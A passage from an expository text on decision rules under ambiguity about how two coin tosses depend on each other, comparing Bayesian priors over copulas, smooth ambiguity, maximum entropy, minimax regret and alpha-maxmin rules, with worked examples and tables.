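| The same prior with aversion to ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 44.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 42 |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 75 per cent worst case, 25 per cent best case | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37.5 |

**A prior over copulas.** A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible dependences and averages over them. With a uniform prior on m, the probability of a match, the average is ½ before the first toss and after either result, so the agent never reverses a decision. The prior also lets the agent learn. After k matches in n independent pairs of tosses, the probability of another match is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten matches in a row. A max-min agent who starts with every fixed value of m and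 updates each separately learns almost nothing, because ten matches rule out only m = 0. Such an agent needs a statistical rule for narrowing the set.

The weakness of this approach is that the prior can be hard to choose. The coins have one unknown number and an obvious symmetry to guide the choice, but continuous variables have infinitely many possible copulas and no obviously neutral way to weight them.

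A Bayesian can also be cautious. In the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, the agent applies a concave function to the expected payoff under each dependence before averaging. With a square root and a uniform prior on the probability m of a match, the average of √m is 2/3, so the bet on a match is worth (2/3)² = 0.44. This is less extreme than the worst-case value of 0, but the agent is still dynamically inconsistent, as under the worst-case rule, because it would pay 0.45 for a bet on the second coin before the first toss and refuse to pay that after it.

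Another approach, maximum entropy, is to choose the joint distribution with the highest entropy. The entropy of a joint distribution equals the sum of the entropies of its marginals minus their mutual information, which is zero under independence and positive otherwise. When only the marginals are known, the rule therefore selects independence.

In *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities*, Giordano (2026) relates this choice to a worst-case forecasting problem. A forecaster announces a joint distribution q and receives the score log q(x, y) when the outcome is (x, y). The independent distribution has the highest worst-case expected score. Its logarithm is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, so its expected score is the same under every dependence. But a forecast that is safe under this score may still lead to a bad decision in another problem.

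Giordano gives an example in which two divisions of a firm must choose a technical standard. Each receives a recommendation and knows only how often each recommendation occurs. If they assume independence, they take the probability m that their recommendations match to be ½, and following the recommendations is optimal for both. In fact the recommendations always differ, so m is 0 and the divisions never coordinate.

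The maximum entropy result also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Splitting "both heads" into two separately labelled outcomes raises the probability of a match from 0.50 to about 0.59, although the coins are the same.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the expected payoff of an action and that of the best available action under the true distribution. If the bet on a match costs 0.45, the largest regret from buying is 0.45, when m = 0, and the largest regret from refusing is 0.55, when m = 1, so the agent buys. Under this rule, the agent makes the same choice about the second coin before and after the first toss.

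But adding an option that nobody chooses can reverse this decision. Suppose the agent can also place a double bet that the coins differ, which costs 0.90 and pays 2 if they do.

| | Regret if m = 0 | Regret if m = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet on a match | 1.55 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Refuse all bets | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Buy the double bet on a difference | 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

The agent now refuses all bets, although the bet on a match has not changed. Max-min expected utility cannot produce this reversal, because the value it assigns to each action does not depend on which other actions are available.

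A rule that mixes the best and worst cases gives weight α to the worst expected payoff and 1 − α to the best. A bet that the coins match and a bet that they differ are then each worth 1 − α. With α = 0.75, the agent pays 0.45 for a bet on the second coin before the first toss but not after it. This reversal disappears if α is below 0.55. But if α is below ½, the agent values both bets at more than ½ and so prefers either of them to tossing a third coin to choose between them, which violates uncertainty aversion.

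Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) designed an experiment to distinguish models like this one from models like the smooth ambiguity model. The two kinds differ on whether wanting to hedge independent ambiguities makes a randomised act more appealing. Among participants whose choices were sensitive to ambiguity, the results gave more support to the smooth kind.
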